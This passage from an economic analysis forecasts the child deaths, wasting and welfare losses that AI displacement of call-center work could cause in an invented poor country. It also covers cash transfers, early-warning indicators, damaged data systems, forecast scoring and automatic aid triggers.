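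8. Do the results vary between countries? Identical percentage increases in rich and poor countries suggest that the model ignores local conditions.
9. How much of the total comes from one country? An error there could change the whole forecast.
10. Do forecasts that agree use different evidence? Two calculations with the same elasticity will share its errors.
11. What data would show that the forecast was wrong, and when will they be available?

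## A forecast worked through from lost income to deaths and welfare

The country in this example is invented. It has 30 million people, 1 million births a year and an economy of $60 billion, or $2,000 per person. Under-5 mortality is 60 per 1,000 births, so about 60,000 young children die in a normal year. Of its 4.5 million children under 5, 8 percent, or 360,000, suffer from wasting. Call centers and back offices with foreign clients earn 5 percent of GDP and employ 200,000 people.

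AI takes half of that work in a single year. The forecast covers the first full year after the loss and compares it with the path the country would have followed if the clients had stayed. It assumes the government responds as governments usually did in past downturns, because the published elasticities already reflect those responses.

### From lost orders to child deaths

Losing half the orders costs the country 2.5 percent of GDP directly. Laid-off workers and the exporters' suppliers then spend less, so other businesses lose income too. With a multiplier of 1.6, each lost dollar of exports reduces GDP by $1.60, so GDP ends 4 percent below the baseline.

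The elasticity of 0.29 implied by the results of Cardona and colleagues is a convenient starting point because it covers all children under 5. The whole forecast is then one multiplication:

60,000 deaths × 0.05 × 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.29 = 696 extra deaths.

Under-5 mortality is 60.7 per 1,000 instead of 60. If it would otherwise have fallen by 1.5 percent that year, the country would have had 900 fewer deaths than the year before. About 700 extra deaths offset most of that decline, so the total still falls slightly, and a household survey would probably not detect the difference.

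Other estimates give quite different answers for the same 4 percent loss.

| Estimate | Effect of a 1 percent fall in GDP | Extra deaths in a year | Ages covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardona and colleagues, main model | 0.29 percent more deaths | 700 | Under 5 |
| Cardona and colleagues, no control variables | 0.4 percent more deaths | 960 | Under 5 |
| Shapira and colleagues, lower-middle-income countries | 0.24 more deaths per 1,000 births | 960 | Under 1 |
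| Baird and colleagues | 0.40 more deaths per 1,000 births | 1,600 | Under 1 |
| Shapira and colleagues, low-income countries | 0.48 more deaths per 1,000 births | 1,920 | Under 1 |
| Schady and Smitz, threshold of 15 percent | No consistent effect for a loss this small | 0 | Under 1 |

The infant estimates leave out children aged 1 to 4. If 18,000 of the 60,000 deaths are at those ages, an elasticity of 0.29 adds about 200 deaths.

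A country with $2,000 per person is in the lower-middle-income group, so 960 infant deaths, or nearly 1,200 deaths under age 5, is a reasonable high forecast. The main Cardona figure is probably somewhat low here because it partly reflects slow changes, and this loss is sudden.

The threshold estimate deserves only a little weight. It comes mainly from middle-income countries, and infant mortality here is 42 per 1,000, high enough that small income losses probably do cause infant deaths. If the threshold is real, this industry could disappear completely without causing any infant deaths, since GDP would fall by only 8 percent. A 10 percent chance that the threshold is real would therefore lower the expected toll from about 700 deaths to 630.

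Adult deaths need a separate estimate. If 40,000 of the 100,000 displaced workers are men with an annual risk of death of 2 in 1,000, the 23 percent increase found in Brazil means about 18 extra deaths a year. The wider slump could cause more deaths than that. Adult mortality in Brazil rose by about 0.35 percent for each percentage point of unemployment, so if 150,000 adults die here in a normal year, a one-point rise would add about 500 deaths. That figure is very uncertain, partly because few people in a mostly informal economy can afford to be unemployed.

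### How many more children are wasted

The two estimates from Headey and Ruel, one based on gross national income and the other on GDP, imply that a 4 percent shortfall raises wasting by 5.8 to 7.1 percent. From a baseline of 360,000 wasted children, that adds about 21,000 to 26,000 more and raises the rate from 8 percent to about 8.5 percent. The confidence intervals around the two estimates widen the range to 6,000 to 45,000 additional children.

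Severe wasting responds more strongly. If 90,000 children are severely wasted initially, the same two measures give 8,000 to 10,500 more. Most of these children are already part of the 21,000 to 26,000, and some may be among the 700 who die, so converting the wasting figure into deaths could count some deaths twice.

The speed of the loss matters because the estimates use one year's growth. If the clients left evenly over three years, growth would fall short by only about 1.3 points a year, and the formula would give 7,000 to 8,500 more children with wasting in each of those years. Under the formula, wasting returns to normal once growth does, even though national income stays below its old path. That is probably too optimistic for families who never replace the lost wage.

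Silva and colleagues provide a rough check. They found that wasting rose 5.4 percent in years when incomes fell, which would mean about 19,000 more wasted children. But the agreement is partly luck, because they counted only actual falls in income. If income per person normally grows by 5 percent a year, a 4 percent shortfall leaves growth of about 1 percent, which their method would not count as a shock.

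### Which input matters most

The death forecast multiplies its inputs, so doubling any one of them doubles the forecast number of deaths. The more uncertain an input is, the more uncertainty it adds to the forecast. The next table changes one input at a time and holds the rest at their central values. The range for the elasticity is Shapira and colleagues' confidence interval for infants in lower-middle-income countries, applied here to all children under 5. The other ranges are judgments.

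| Input | Low | Central | High | Extra deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the work that AI takes | 10 percent | 50 percent | 80 percent | 140 to 1,110 |
| Elasticity | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 500 to 1,370 |
| Multiplier | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 440 to 960 |
| Industry's share of GDP | 4 percent | 5 percent | 6 percent | 560 to 840 |
| Under-5 mortality per 1,000 births | 54 | 60 | 66 | 630 to 770 |

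AI's share of the work has the widest range, and the elasticity's range is nearly as wide. If the forecaster allows for the threshold by lowering the bottom of the elasticity range to zero, the elasticity matters most. Better mortality records would barely narrow the forecast, but they would help anyone checking it later.

Changing one input at a time understates the total uncertainty. The toll is about 45 with every input at its low value and about 4,000 with every input at its high value. Both extremes are unlikely, but a reader who saw only the table might mistake 1,370 for the worst case.

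A conditional forecast takes the size of the shock as given, which removes the first row. Varying only the elasticity and the multiplier together gives 300 to 1,900 extra deaths. The forecaster could publish that range along with a separate, small probability of no extra deaths.

### Adding a cash transfer

Suppose the government sends cash to the poorest 40 percent of people, whose incomes average $750 and make up 15 percent of national income. Replacing the 4 percent they lose would cost $30 per person, or $360 million if all of them received it. If 60 percent of the extra child deaths would have been in these families and the payments reach 80 percent of them, the program would prevent about 340 of the 700 deaths. That estimate may be too high, because cash payments to families do not restock clinics that have lost their funding.

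The payments cost $288 million, or about $860,000 for each child saved. The Center for Global Development estimates that health aid saves a life for $3,457, so a government that cared only about child deaths would protect its clinics first. Most of the cash's benefit is the income itself, which families also need for rent, school and debts.

Evidence from existing programs is much more encouraging. *A conversation with Aaron Richterman*, an interview with a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, describes his research on government cash transfers in 37 countries. The programs reduced mortality by 8 percent among children under 5 and by 20 percent among adult women. The effects tended to be larger where programs covered more people or paid more, and in countries with low life expectancy and weak health care. An 8 percent reduction here would mean 4,800 fewer child deaths a year, almost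 seven times the toll of the shock.

The size of the payments may explain much of the gap between 340 and 4,800. If a transfer raised poor families' incomes by 20 percent instead of 4, an elasticity of 0.29 would imply about 5 percent fewer deaths among their children, not far from 8 percent. But if the country already has such a program, a forecaster can't subtract 4,800 deaths, because the baseline includes the program's benefits. A new program would also need time to find and pay people, and each month of delay in the first year would mean preventing a twelfth fewer of the deaths it could have prevented that year.

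The estimated benefit can also change with the comparison. According to *Evaluation and Forecasting Analysis of the Association of Conditional Cash Transfer*, expanding cash transfers in Latin America during an economic crisis could prevent 153,601 deaths of children under 5 by 2030, compared with responding with austerity. The gain should be smaller for a government that would otherwise have kept its existing program.

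Long-running programs may also help adults. *Health effects of the Brazilian Conditional Cash Transfer programme over 20 years* estimates that Brazil's program prevented 713,083 deaths at all ages over two decades, and that expanding it could prevent another 683,721 by 2030. The clearest effects were on deaths of young children and hospital admissions of people over 70. The projection deserves some caution because it has almost as many deaths prevented in a much shorter period, and assumes that the past relationship between the program and deaths will hold when the program is larger.

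Sending the money only to displaced call-center workers would probably save fewer children, because many of those workers belong to better-off households.

### Putting deaths and income on one scale

A finance ministry may want to compare 700 deaths with a 4 percent loss of income. Finkelstein and colleagues made this kind of comparison for NAFTA by asking what percentage of lifetime consumption would be worth as much to a person as the agreement's combined effects on income and life expectancy. Their formula is

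welfare change = consumption change + change in life expectancy × (V/c + 1/(g − 1)).

All the changes are percentages. V is the value of a statistical life year, the amount of consumption people would give up for one more expected year of life, and c is annual consumption. g is the degree of risk aversion, which determines how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. The study sets g to 2, so an extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone who consumes half as much.

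For 45-year-old men, the inputs are the 0.11 percent rise in real wages and the 0.093 percent loss of remaining life expectancy, which is as if about 3 in 100 of them had lost a year. Finkelstein and colleagues tried two values for a life year, twice and five times annual consumption:

- At twice consumption, 0.11 − 0.093 × (2 + 1) = −0.17 percent.
- At five times consumption, 0.11 − 0.093 × (5 + 1) = −0.45 percent.

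These men therefore go from a small gain to a loss. The average loss across all ages and both sexes is 0.18 to 0.47 percent, but 25-year-old women still gain slightly because NAFTA barely changed their life expectancy.

The last term in the formula appears to be a mistake. If a life year is worth five years of consumption, losing 1 percent of one's remaining years should be equivalent to losing about 5 percent of consumption, but the formula gives 6 percent. The 1/(g − 1) cancels out when the approximation is derived from the study's definitions. Without it, the loss for 45-year-old men is 0.08 to 0.35 percent, so NAFTA still makes them worse off, but by less.

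Suppose consumption in the invented country falls by the same 4 percent as GDP, life expectancy at birth is 65, and both the income loss and the higher mortality are permanent. An extra 0.7 deaths per 1,000 births, each taking away about 65 years of life, lowers a newborn's life expectancy by 0.07 percent. The published formula gives a welfare loss of 4.2 to 4.4 percent, and the corrected one gives 4.1 to 4.4 percent. Mortality adds at most a tenth to the large income loss here, whereas it reversed the result for NAFTA because the income gain was tiny.

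The formula describes one average person, so it misses how unevenly the income loss falls. If 8 percent of people lose half their consumption and everyone else loses nothing, the average loss is still 4 percent. But with g at 2, facing that risk is as bad as a certain loss of 7.4 percent. These concentrated losses may also cause some of the deaths. Finkelstein and colleagues suggest that the deaths could serve as a proxy for large drops in consumption that averages miss, so adding a separate allowance for those drops could count part of the harm twice.

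A similar calculation can make an economic slump look much less harmful. In their study of the Great Recession, Finkelstein and colleagues found that accounting for lower mortality more than halved what a 45-year-old would pay to avoid future recessions, assuming a year of life is worth five times annual consumption. In their model, recessions might benefit elderly people. They caution that the model leaves out harm to job satisfaction, wellbeing and the careers of people just entering the labor market. These are among the harms that AI displacement seems most likely to cause.

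### Healthy years and life satisfaction

Health agencies often combine death and illness in one measure, the disability-adjusted life year (DALY). One DALY is the loss of one year of healthy life. A death counts as all the years the person would otherwise have lived, and an illness counts as its duration multiplied by a weight between 0, for full health, and 1, for a state as bad as death.

The 696 child deaths account for about 45,000 DALYs, at 65 years each. If 24,000 more children are wasted throughout the year, at a disability weight of 0.1, that adds 2,400. If 10,000 displaced workers are depressed for a year, at a weight of 0.2, that adds another 2,000. Both weights are invented. Some analysts count future years less than present ones. Discounting by 3 percent a year would reduce the total for the deaths to about 20,000 DALYs but hardly change the total for this year's illness.

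DALYs leave out poverty unless it makes someone ill. A family that loses its savings and takes its children out of school, but stays healthy, adds nothing to the count.

Life-satisfaction measures can include that family. Surveys ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, and the unit is one point for one person for one year, sometimes called a WELLBY. If each of the 100,000 displaced workers loses one point for a year, and the fall in national income lowers life satisfaction by an average of 0.03 points across the country's 30 million people, the first loss totals 100,000 points and the second 900,000.

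Deaths are harder to include because the analyst has to choose a neutral score, the level of life satisfaction at which being alive is no better or worse than being dead. If people would have rated their lives at 5 on average, the 45,000 lost years are worth 225,000 points with a neutral score of 0 and 135,000 with a neutral score of 2. Asking people how satisfied they are doesn't reveal the neutral score, and babies can't be surveyed at all.

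The next table compares one year's harm on each scale. The last row measures harm in years of average consumption, where one life year is worth two to five years of consumption.

| Measure | Child deaths | Illness or distress from job loss | Lower income |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALYs, no discounting | 45,000 | 4,400, including wasting | 0 |
| Life satisfaction, in point-years | 135,000 to 225,000 | 100,000 | 900,000 |
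| Years of average consumption | 90,000 to 225,000 | Not counted | 1.2 million |

Two ministries could agree on every number in the forecast and still choose different policies. A health ministry that uses DALYs would focus on preventing child deaths, while a finance ministry that uses either of the other measures would focus on restoring incomes.

### The dispute over valuing lives by income

If a life year is valued at a multiple of consumption, it is worth more in a richer country. At five times consumption, a year is worth $250,000 for an American who consumes $50,000 and $7,500 for someone in the invented country who consumes $1,500, a ratio of about 33 to 1.

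Economists who defend the method say it respects the choices people would make for themselves. A poor country that valued each life year at $250,000 would build very safe roads with money its citizens would rather spend on food. This is a good argument when the same people pay and benefit.

It is much weaker for AI displacement, because the gains and losses can fall in different countries. Suppose the foreign clients save $1 billion a year by using AI. Valued at local incomes, the 45,000 lost years are worth about $340 million, so the savings outweigh the deaths. At the American value, the same years are worth about $11 billion, far more than the savings. Critics object that willingness to pay is low when people lack money, so it is a poor measure of how much they want to live.

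The NAFTA model also has a technical problem when applied to a poor country. Finkelstein and colleagues based their multiples of two and five on American estimates. If a life year is worth five times consumption at $50,000 and the rest of the model stays the same, the value of a life year falls to zero when consumption is about $8,300 and is negative below that. The model would then absurdly imply that almost everyone in the invented country would be better off dead. Using the same multiples there avoids the problem, but that assumption needs local evidence.

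One alternative is to give every life year the same value wherever it is lost, as DALYs do. Another is to give more weight to a dollar that goes to a poorer person. If a dollar's weight is inversely proportional to the person's consumption, a dollar in the invented country counts 33 times as much as one in the United States, which exactly cancels the difference in the value of a life year. Each dollar of income the country loses would then also count 33 times as much as a dollar an average American gains.

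## Indicators to watch, and how to score a forecast

If AI removes jobs quickly, employment data will show the losses months or years before death counts show any effect. A forecaster can use the early data to check whether the assumed shock is happening, and the later data to check whether it causes the predicted harm.

### From first signs to deaths

The table lists indicators in roughly the order they would change. The delay is the time between an event and the published figure. Most delays are approximate.

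| Indicator | Source and frequency | Delay | Coverage of poor countries | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI use by occupation | AI companies' reports, every few months | Weeks to months | Poor, since few people there use AI | Use rises but no jobs go |
| Vacancies and entry-level hiring | Job sites and payroll firms, monthly | Weeks | Mostly formal city jobs | A general hiring slump |
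| Service-export orders | Exporters and their associations, often yearly | Up to a year | The main exporting countries | Clients move work to a rival country |
| Payrolls | Social insurance records, monthly | 1 to 2 months | Formal workers only | Firms move staff off the books |
| Remittances | Central banks, monthly | 1 to 3 months | Good for official channels | Migrants switch to informal channels |
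| Tax receipts | Finance ministries, monthly | 1 to 2 months for payroll tax | Uneven | A change in tax rates or deadlines |
| Food prices | Market visits, monthly or less often | Weeks | Fairly good, but getting thinner | The usual rise before a harvest |
| Skipped meals | Household interviews, once or twice a year in many places | Weeks to months | Shrinking | The hungry season |
| Clinic visits and admissions for severe wasting | Health ministries, monthly | 1 to 3 months | Wide but patchy | A new clinic opens |
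| Deaths | Registers, yearly; household surveys, about every five years | One to several years | Registers poor, surveys better | Registration improves |

The best public example of an early indicator is a dashboard in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), which updates the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues monthly. It covers 25,000 firms that employed 4.6 million workers in November 2022. To keep the sample constant, the lab dropped firms that started, closed or changed payroll provider during the five years covered. If AI helps people start new companies, the dashboard will miss the jobs at those companies and overstate the loss.

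Job postings data come out sooner than payroll data but fluctuate more. In the Revelio Labs *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026), the gap in postings between the occupations most and least exposed to AI narrowed from 40 percent in July 2026 to 29 percent in the September edition. A forecaster who raised the alarm in July would have had to explain the improvement two months later. Waiting for three bad months in a row would avoid many such alarms.

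A long-running trend can also be mistaken for a warning, so an indicator is more informative if it departs from its own past trend. The Stanford lab tracks 12 national signs that AI is transforming the economy and rates two as strong evidence. One of the two is the rising share of income that goes to owners of capital, but that share was rising long before generative AI.

Orders for exported services should change early, but public data on them is published with a delay. A ministry could ask its 20 largest exporters each month how many positions their foreign clients are paying for. The survey would cost little and would probably give several months' more warning than annual industry statistics.

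When clinics close, admission records can mislead in both directions. Suppose 100 clinics each admit 10 children for severe wasting, then 20 clinics close and half of their patients go to the clinics that remain. Total admissions fall by 10 percent, from 1,000 to 900, while admissions at each open clinic rise by 12.5 percent, even though the number of sick children hasn't changed. This is a problem in Somalia, where 205 clinics that fed malnourished children have closed for lack of money, according to NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026).

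### The state of the data systems

The 2025 aid cuts damaged most of the systems that measure hunger and death in poor countries. The Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), which supply the birth histories behind the infant mortality elasticities, lost their US funding in February 2025. Canceling the five-year, $236.8 million contract halted more than two dozen surveys, according to Devex's *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut*.

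The surveys have partly recovered. PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026) reports that the Gates Foundation gave $39 million and Bloomberg Philanthropies $4 million, and that 15 surveys were under way in May 2026. Over the three years of the Gates grant, the two gifts average about $14 million a year, compared with $47 million a year under the old contract. Countries and other donors also pay for individual surveys.

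The Gates grant ends in 2028. Surveys can only record deaths that have already happened, so much of the evidence on a job shock in 2027 would depend on surveys that nobody has yet agreed to fund. The DHS supplied 57 percent of the under-5 mortality data and 48 percent of the adult mortality data that the United Nations used for the least developed countries in its 2024 population estimates.

National statistical offices can't easily fill the gap. The Task Force on Sustainable Demographic and Health Statistics through Surveys, a UN body, asked offices in 130 low- and middle-income countries about their budgets (*A Rapid Assessment of Impact and Resilience on National Statistical Systems*, 2025). Of the 65 that gave usable answers, 45 had lost funding since January 2025, including all 11 in low-income countries. The cuts affected 181 surveys, of which about one in six was canceled and three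 in ten were delayed. Only half of the offices replied, and those with funding problems may have been more likely to reply.

FEWS NET, the US famine early-warning network, went offline in January 2025 and missed two of that year's three regular assessments. It came back, but its August 2026 outlook for food aid left out Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen. The State Department told NPR that reporting on all three would resume in September. Jeremy Konyndyk, a former senior USAID official, thinks the government did not want its own system to document the damage from its aid cuts. The department said coverage had always varied with need, access, cost and policy priorities.

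The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, interviews households in person and by phone about what they eat. It completed 800,000 interviews in 2025, down from 1.1 million in 2024, according to the Center for Global Development's *The Coming Humanitarian Data Drought* (2026). Eighteen of its country offices ran real-time monitoring, down from 35 in 2022. Staff still covered more than 2,000 food markets but visited them a third less often. All of WFP's data collection costs about $30 million a year, so restoring it would cost little compared with the aid that the data helps direct.

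WFP and Google Research can now forecast households' food consumption 30 days ahead with 95 percent accuracy, according to the same article. A forecast of no change might also score well over 30 days, so the 95 percent figure is hard to judge without that comparison. The model needs interview data for training, so it can't fully replace interviews.

Missing data can make conditions appear to improve. WFP's global count of people facing acute hunger fell from 343 million in 2024 to 318 million in 2025, mainly because it covered fewer countries, according to the Center for Global Development. In Sudan, a 2026 analysis covered 56 of 195 localities, home to 8.3 million of the country's 47.5 million people, according to the East African working group FSNWG (2026). A forecaster should compare only places that appear in both years' data.

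The World Bank's *Global food security monitoring goes dark* (2026) reports that 18 of the 65 countries in this year's main global report on food crises had no usable data. It estimates that 44 million of the 335 million people in crisis-affected areas live in those countries and calls this nearly one in three, but the correct share is 13 percent. The error may come from the share of countries without usable data, which is 28 percent.

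Death registration was weak long before the cuts. African countries registered about one death in ten between 2013 and 2018 (Down To Earth, *Only 10% deaths in Africa are registered*). If a country goes from registering 10 percent of deaths to 11 percent, its registered deaths rise by a tenth even if no more people die. Only 18 percent of countries report deaths to the World Health Organization within a year (WHO, *Global health gains face threat of reversal*, 2026). Of the 61 million people who died in 2023, about 12 million have a usable cause of death on record (WHO, *World health statistics 2026 a visual summary*). A forecast of suicides or heart deaths in a low-income country will therefore be almost impossible to check.

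### Telling AI from a recession, a war or a drought

A rise in hunger after AI layoffs may have another cause, and each cause tends to leave a different pattern. AI should reduce office jobs exposed to it while output holds up, whereas a recession also hits construction and shops, and output falls. A drought hurts farming districts first, and satellites can detect the damage to crops. War harms the districts near the fighting, whatever work people do there.

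Timing alone is a poor guide to whether AI caused a rise in unemployment. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) used US unemployment insurance claims to estimate each occupation's unemployment risk. The risk in AI-exposed occupations started rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out that November. Interest rates were rising too. Frank and colleagues found a large apparent effect on exposed workers after ChatGPT's release when they ignored interest rates, but it almost disappeared when they allowed exposed occupations to respond more strongly to those rates.

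That result depends on whether exposed occupations are more sensitive to interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, using a different measure, found that they were not. The insurance records also end in October 2025 and exclude graduates who have never had a job, the group in which AI's effect seems largest. Still, Frank and colleagues found that graduates were entering exposed jobs at lower rates before ChatGPT was released, which makes it harder to blame AI for the whole decline.

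Some measures of AI activity rise in a recession simply because other hiring falls faster than AI hiring. Suppose a tenth of all hiring is for AI-related jobs. If total hiring falls by 20 percent and AI hiring by only 10 percent, AI's share rises from 10 to 11.25 percent. A researcher could then mistake the recession's job losses for an effect of AI. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) describes this problem in a comparison of countries and occupations. Occupations exposed to AI did relatively worse in years when a country's AI hiring index was higher, yet over the whole period they grew faster than less exposed ones.

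Comparing exposed with unexposed occupations removes the effect of shocks that hit both equally, but it can exaggerate job losses. Suppose each group has 1,000 workers, and AI displaces 100 people from the exposed group who all find work in the unexposed one. The exposed group now has 900 workers and the unexposed group has 1,100, a gap of 200, although nobody is out of work. A forecaster should report total employment along with the gap.

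The comparison can also miss real losses. In surveys, US workers report that AI saves them 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their hours. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) examines whether existing studies could detect the effect if employers turned all of that saved time into job cuts. Each hour spent using AI saves about 0.36 hours, so employment would fall by about 0.36 percent for every 1 percent of work time that involves AI. In Meng and Chen's reanalysis of one prominent study that found no effect, the data allow a fall of up to 0.39 percent. Given their assumptions about how AI use varies between occupations, the study therefore can't rule out that scenario, a loss of about 2 percent of jobs.

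The natural way to estimate the health toll is to compare districts. Suppose wasting rises from 7 to 9 percent in districts with many call centers and from 7 to 8 percent in similar districts without them. The extra percentage point is the best estimate of the harm from lost call-center work. Local comparisons like this one leave out harm that every district shares.

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that one-point difference, each of the two surveys would have to measure about 22,000 children in each group, even if every child were sampled independently. Few national surveys measure that many. Clinic admissions are a better indicator where the same clinics stay open, because they include every child who comes in.

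Researchers have to choose the comparison before they see the results. If AI had no effect and a researcher tried 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5 percent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be 64 percent. Meng and Chen acknowledge that they made several of their choices after seeing the data. In related work, they also found that young workers in exposed occupations had similar relative declines around the 2001 and 2008–2009 recessions, so a forecaster should first run the planned comparison on those years to check that it doesn't falsely show an AI effect.

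A public registry can prove that the plan came before the results. *Impact Evaluation of the Pilot Forecast-based Financing in Nepal* is the registered design for a test of early flood aid. A plan for AI displacement should name the exposed occupations and districts, the version of the exposure scores, the start date, and the adjustments for interest rates, rainfall and conflict.

### Writing and scoring a forecast

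A forecast needs an outcome that two people who disagree would settle in the same way. This one is for an invented country:

> This forecast was written on December 5, 2026. Suppose the statistics office reports that the country's service exporters employ at least 20 percent fewer people in June 2027 than in December 2026. There is then a 30 percent probability that clinics in the ten call-center districts will admit at least 10 percent more children for severe wasting in July–December 2027 than in July–December 2026. Only clinics open in both periods count. The health ministry's figures on March 31, 2028, decide the result. The forecast is void if more than 5 percent of the clinics close or stop reporting.

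Using the same months in both years removes seasonal effects. The last rule deals with clinic closures. If 5 percent of clinics closed and all their patients went to the others, admissions at the remaining clinics would rise by about 5.3 percent, too little to reach the 10 percent threshold.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 30 percent scores (0.3 − 1)², or 0.49, if admissions rise enough, and 0.3², or 0.09, if they don't.

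Forecasters get their best expected score under this rule by publishing the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the probability is 30 percent and publishes that number expects a score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. Publishing 10 percent to sound reassuring raises the expected score to 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.25, which is worse.

One result says little about a forecaster's skill. Suppose three forecasters each cover ten countries, and the event happens in three of them.

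| Forecaster | Probabilities | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always unsure | 50 percent everywhere | 0.25 |
| Knows the average risk | 30 percent everywhere | 0.21 |
| Can tell the countries apart | 80 percent where it happens, 10 percent elsewhere | 0.019 |

The second forecaster is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help decide where to send aid. Ten countries in the same global recession also provide less evidence than ten separate crises would, because one mistake about the recession affects every forecast.

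A range needs a different rule, the interval score, which penalizes both vague and overconfident ranges. For an 80 percent range, the score is the width of the range plus ten times the distance by which the result falls outside it, and lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster predicts 22,000 to 30,000 admissions and another predicts 18,000 to 36,000. If the result is 26,000, they score 8,000 and 18,000. If the result is 33,000, the first forecaster scores 8,000 + 10 × 3,000 = 38,000 and the second still scores 18,000.

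Nobody can score a conditional forecast if its condition never occurs. A forecaster can publish estimates for several sizes of job shock, so that at least one applies, and add unconditional forecasts of early indicators such as exporters' headcount. The unconditional forecasts give some evidence of the forecaster's skill within a year.

Existing forecasts often lack something needed to score them. In June, FEWS NET's *Food Assistance Outlook Brief* (2026) projected that 20.0 to 20.99 million people in Sudan would need food aid in December 2026. The outcome and date are clear, but the brief gives no probability for the range, so the interval score can't be applied. An analysis that covers only 8.3 million people also can't show whether the projection was right, so every forecast should name a backup source.

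### Triggers that release aid automatically

A trigger is a rule, agreed in advance, that releases money when an indicator crosses a threshold. Triggers are meant to avoid months of fundraising and negotiation after the harm has begun. *Five levels of famine prevention* describes one example, Kenya's Hunger Safety Net Programme, which pays more people and makes larger payments when a drought indicator passes a set level.

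The clearest example is a 2020 flood pilot in Bangladesh that Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026) evaluated in *The Importance of Being Early?* The pilot had two thresholds. On July 4, forecasts gave a better than even chance that the Jamuna River would exceed its one-in-five-year flow for three days in a row. WFP then began phoning households to check their details. On July 11, the five-day forecast showed the water reaching 0.85 meters above the official danger level, which released the money. The first payments went out three days later. After the 2019 flood, similar aid had arrived 100 days after the peak.

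Each of 23,434 households received cash worth about two weeks of food spending. Three months later, children in those households were 5 percent more likely to have eaten three meals the day before, and adults reported 18.7 percent higher life satisfaction. The comparison households were on the same lists but had no active account with the one payment company WFP used, so they may have differed in other ways. They also received no cash at all, so the study can't separate the effect of getting money early from the effect of getting money at any time.

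*Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of payment timing in a randomized trial in 138 villages in Nepal and 300 in Bangladesh. Every household in the main comparison received the same amount, either within days of the flood or at least a month later. Before the second group was paid, the first scored 2.4 percent higher on a measure of diet, relied less on coping strategies such as skipping meals, and was less depressed. These differences disappeared once both groups had the money. Early payment modestly reduced hardship for some weeks and didn't leave families worse off later. The trial's main outcomes were food and mental health, so it doesn't show whether early cash saves lives.

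Job losses are harder to predict than floods because no layoff indicator is as accurate as an upstream river gauge. Suppose a serious job shock starts in 20 of every 400 quarters, and an indicator detects 16 of them but also gives a false alarm in 38 of the 380 quiet quarters. Only 16 of its 54 alarms, or 30 percent, are real. Requiring a second, independent indicator of the same quality to agree raises that share to 77 percent, but the pair misses about 7 of the 20 shocks instead of 4. A recession could set off both real-world indicators at once, so the second would raise the share by less than it does here.

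Whether 30 percent is high enough depends on the cost of a false alarm. Suppose a payment costs $10 million and brings benefits worth $40 million in a real shock. If money paid in a false alarm were wasted, the government should pay when the probability is above 25 percent. But poor families still benefit from cash in a normal year. If that benefit is worth $6 million, the break-even probability p satisfies

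40p + 6(1 − p) = 10,

which gives about 12 percent. Humanitarian agencies call this kind of reasoning "no regrets". It is weaker when the money comes from a fixed fund, because a false alarm may leave nothing for the next real crisis.

A country that exports services could copy the two steps from Bangladesh. If postings for exposed jobs were 30 percent lower than a year earlier for three months in a row, officials would update payment lists and contact banks. If the number of people paying social insurance in call-center districts then fell by 5 percent relative to other districts, payments would start. These figures are only starting points, and the government should test them on past data. Lists of long-term poor households would miss workers whose wages have stopped, but social insurance records identify them. Those records don't identify street sellers who have lost customers, so some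 of the money should go to everyone in the poorest neighborhoods.

The trigger doesn't have to establish that AI caused the job losses. A family without a wage needs food whatever the cause, and waiting for a careful comparison of occupations would delay a response that is meant to come early.

Somalia shows that a trigger system can work even where data are poor. The Somalia National Bureau of Statistics' *Biannual update on food and nutrition security crisis risks* (2025) reports 41 critical and 61 heightened risk alerts at district level, based on data up to November 2025. In February 2026, the government activated its national preparedness plan for the first time, which released $50 million from a World Bank crisis fund. Six months later, the FEWS NET outlook no longer covered Somalia. An agreement that relies on a single data source should therefore include a rule for what happens if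 that source stops. For example, the first payment could still go out if preparations have already begun.
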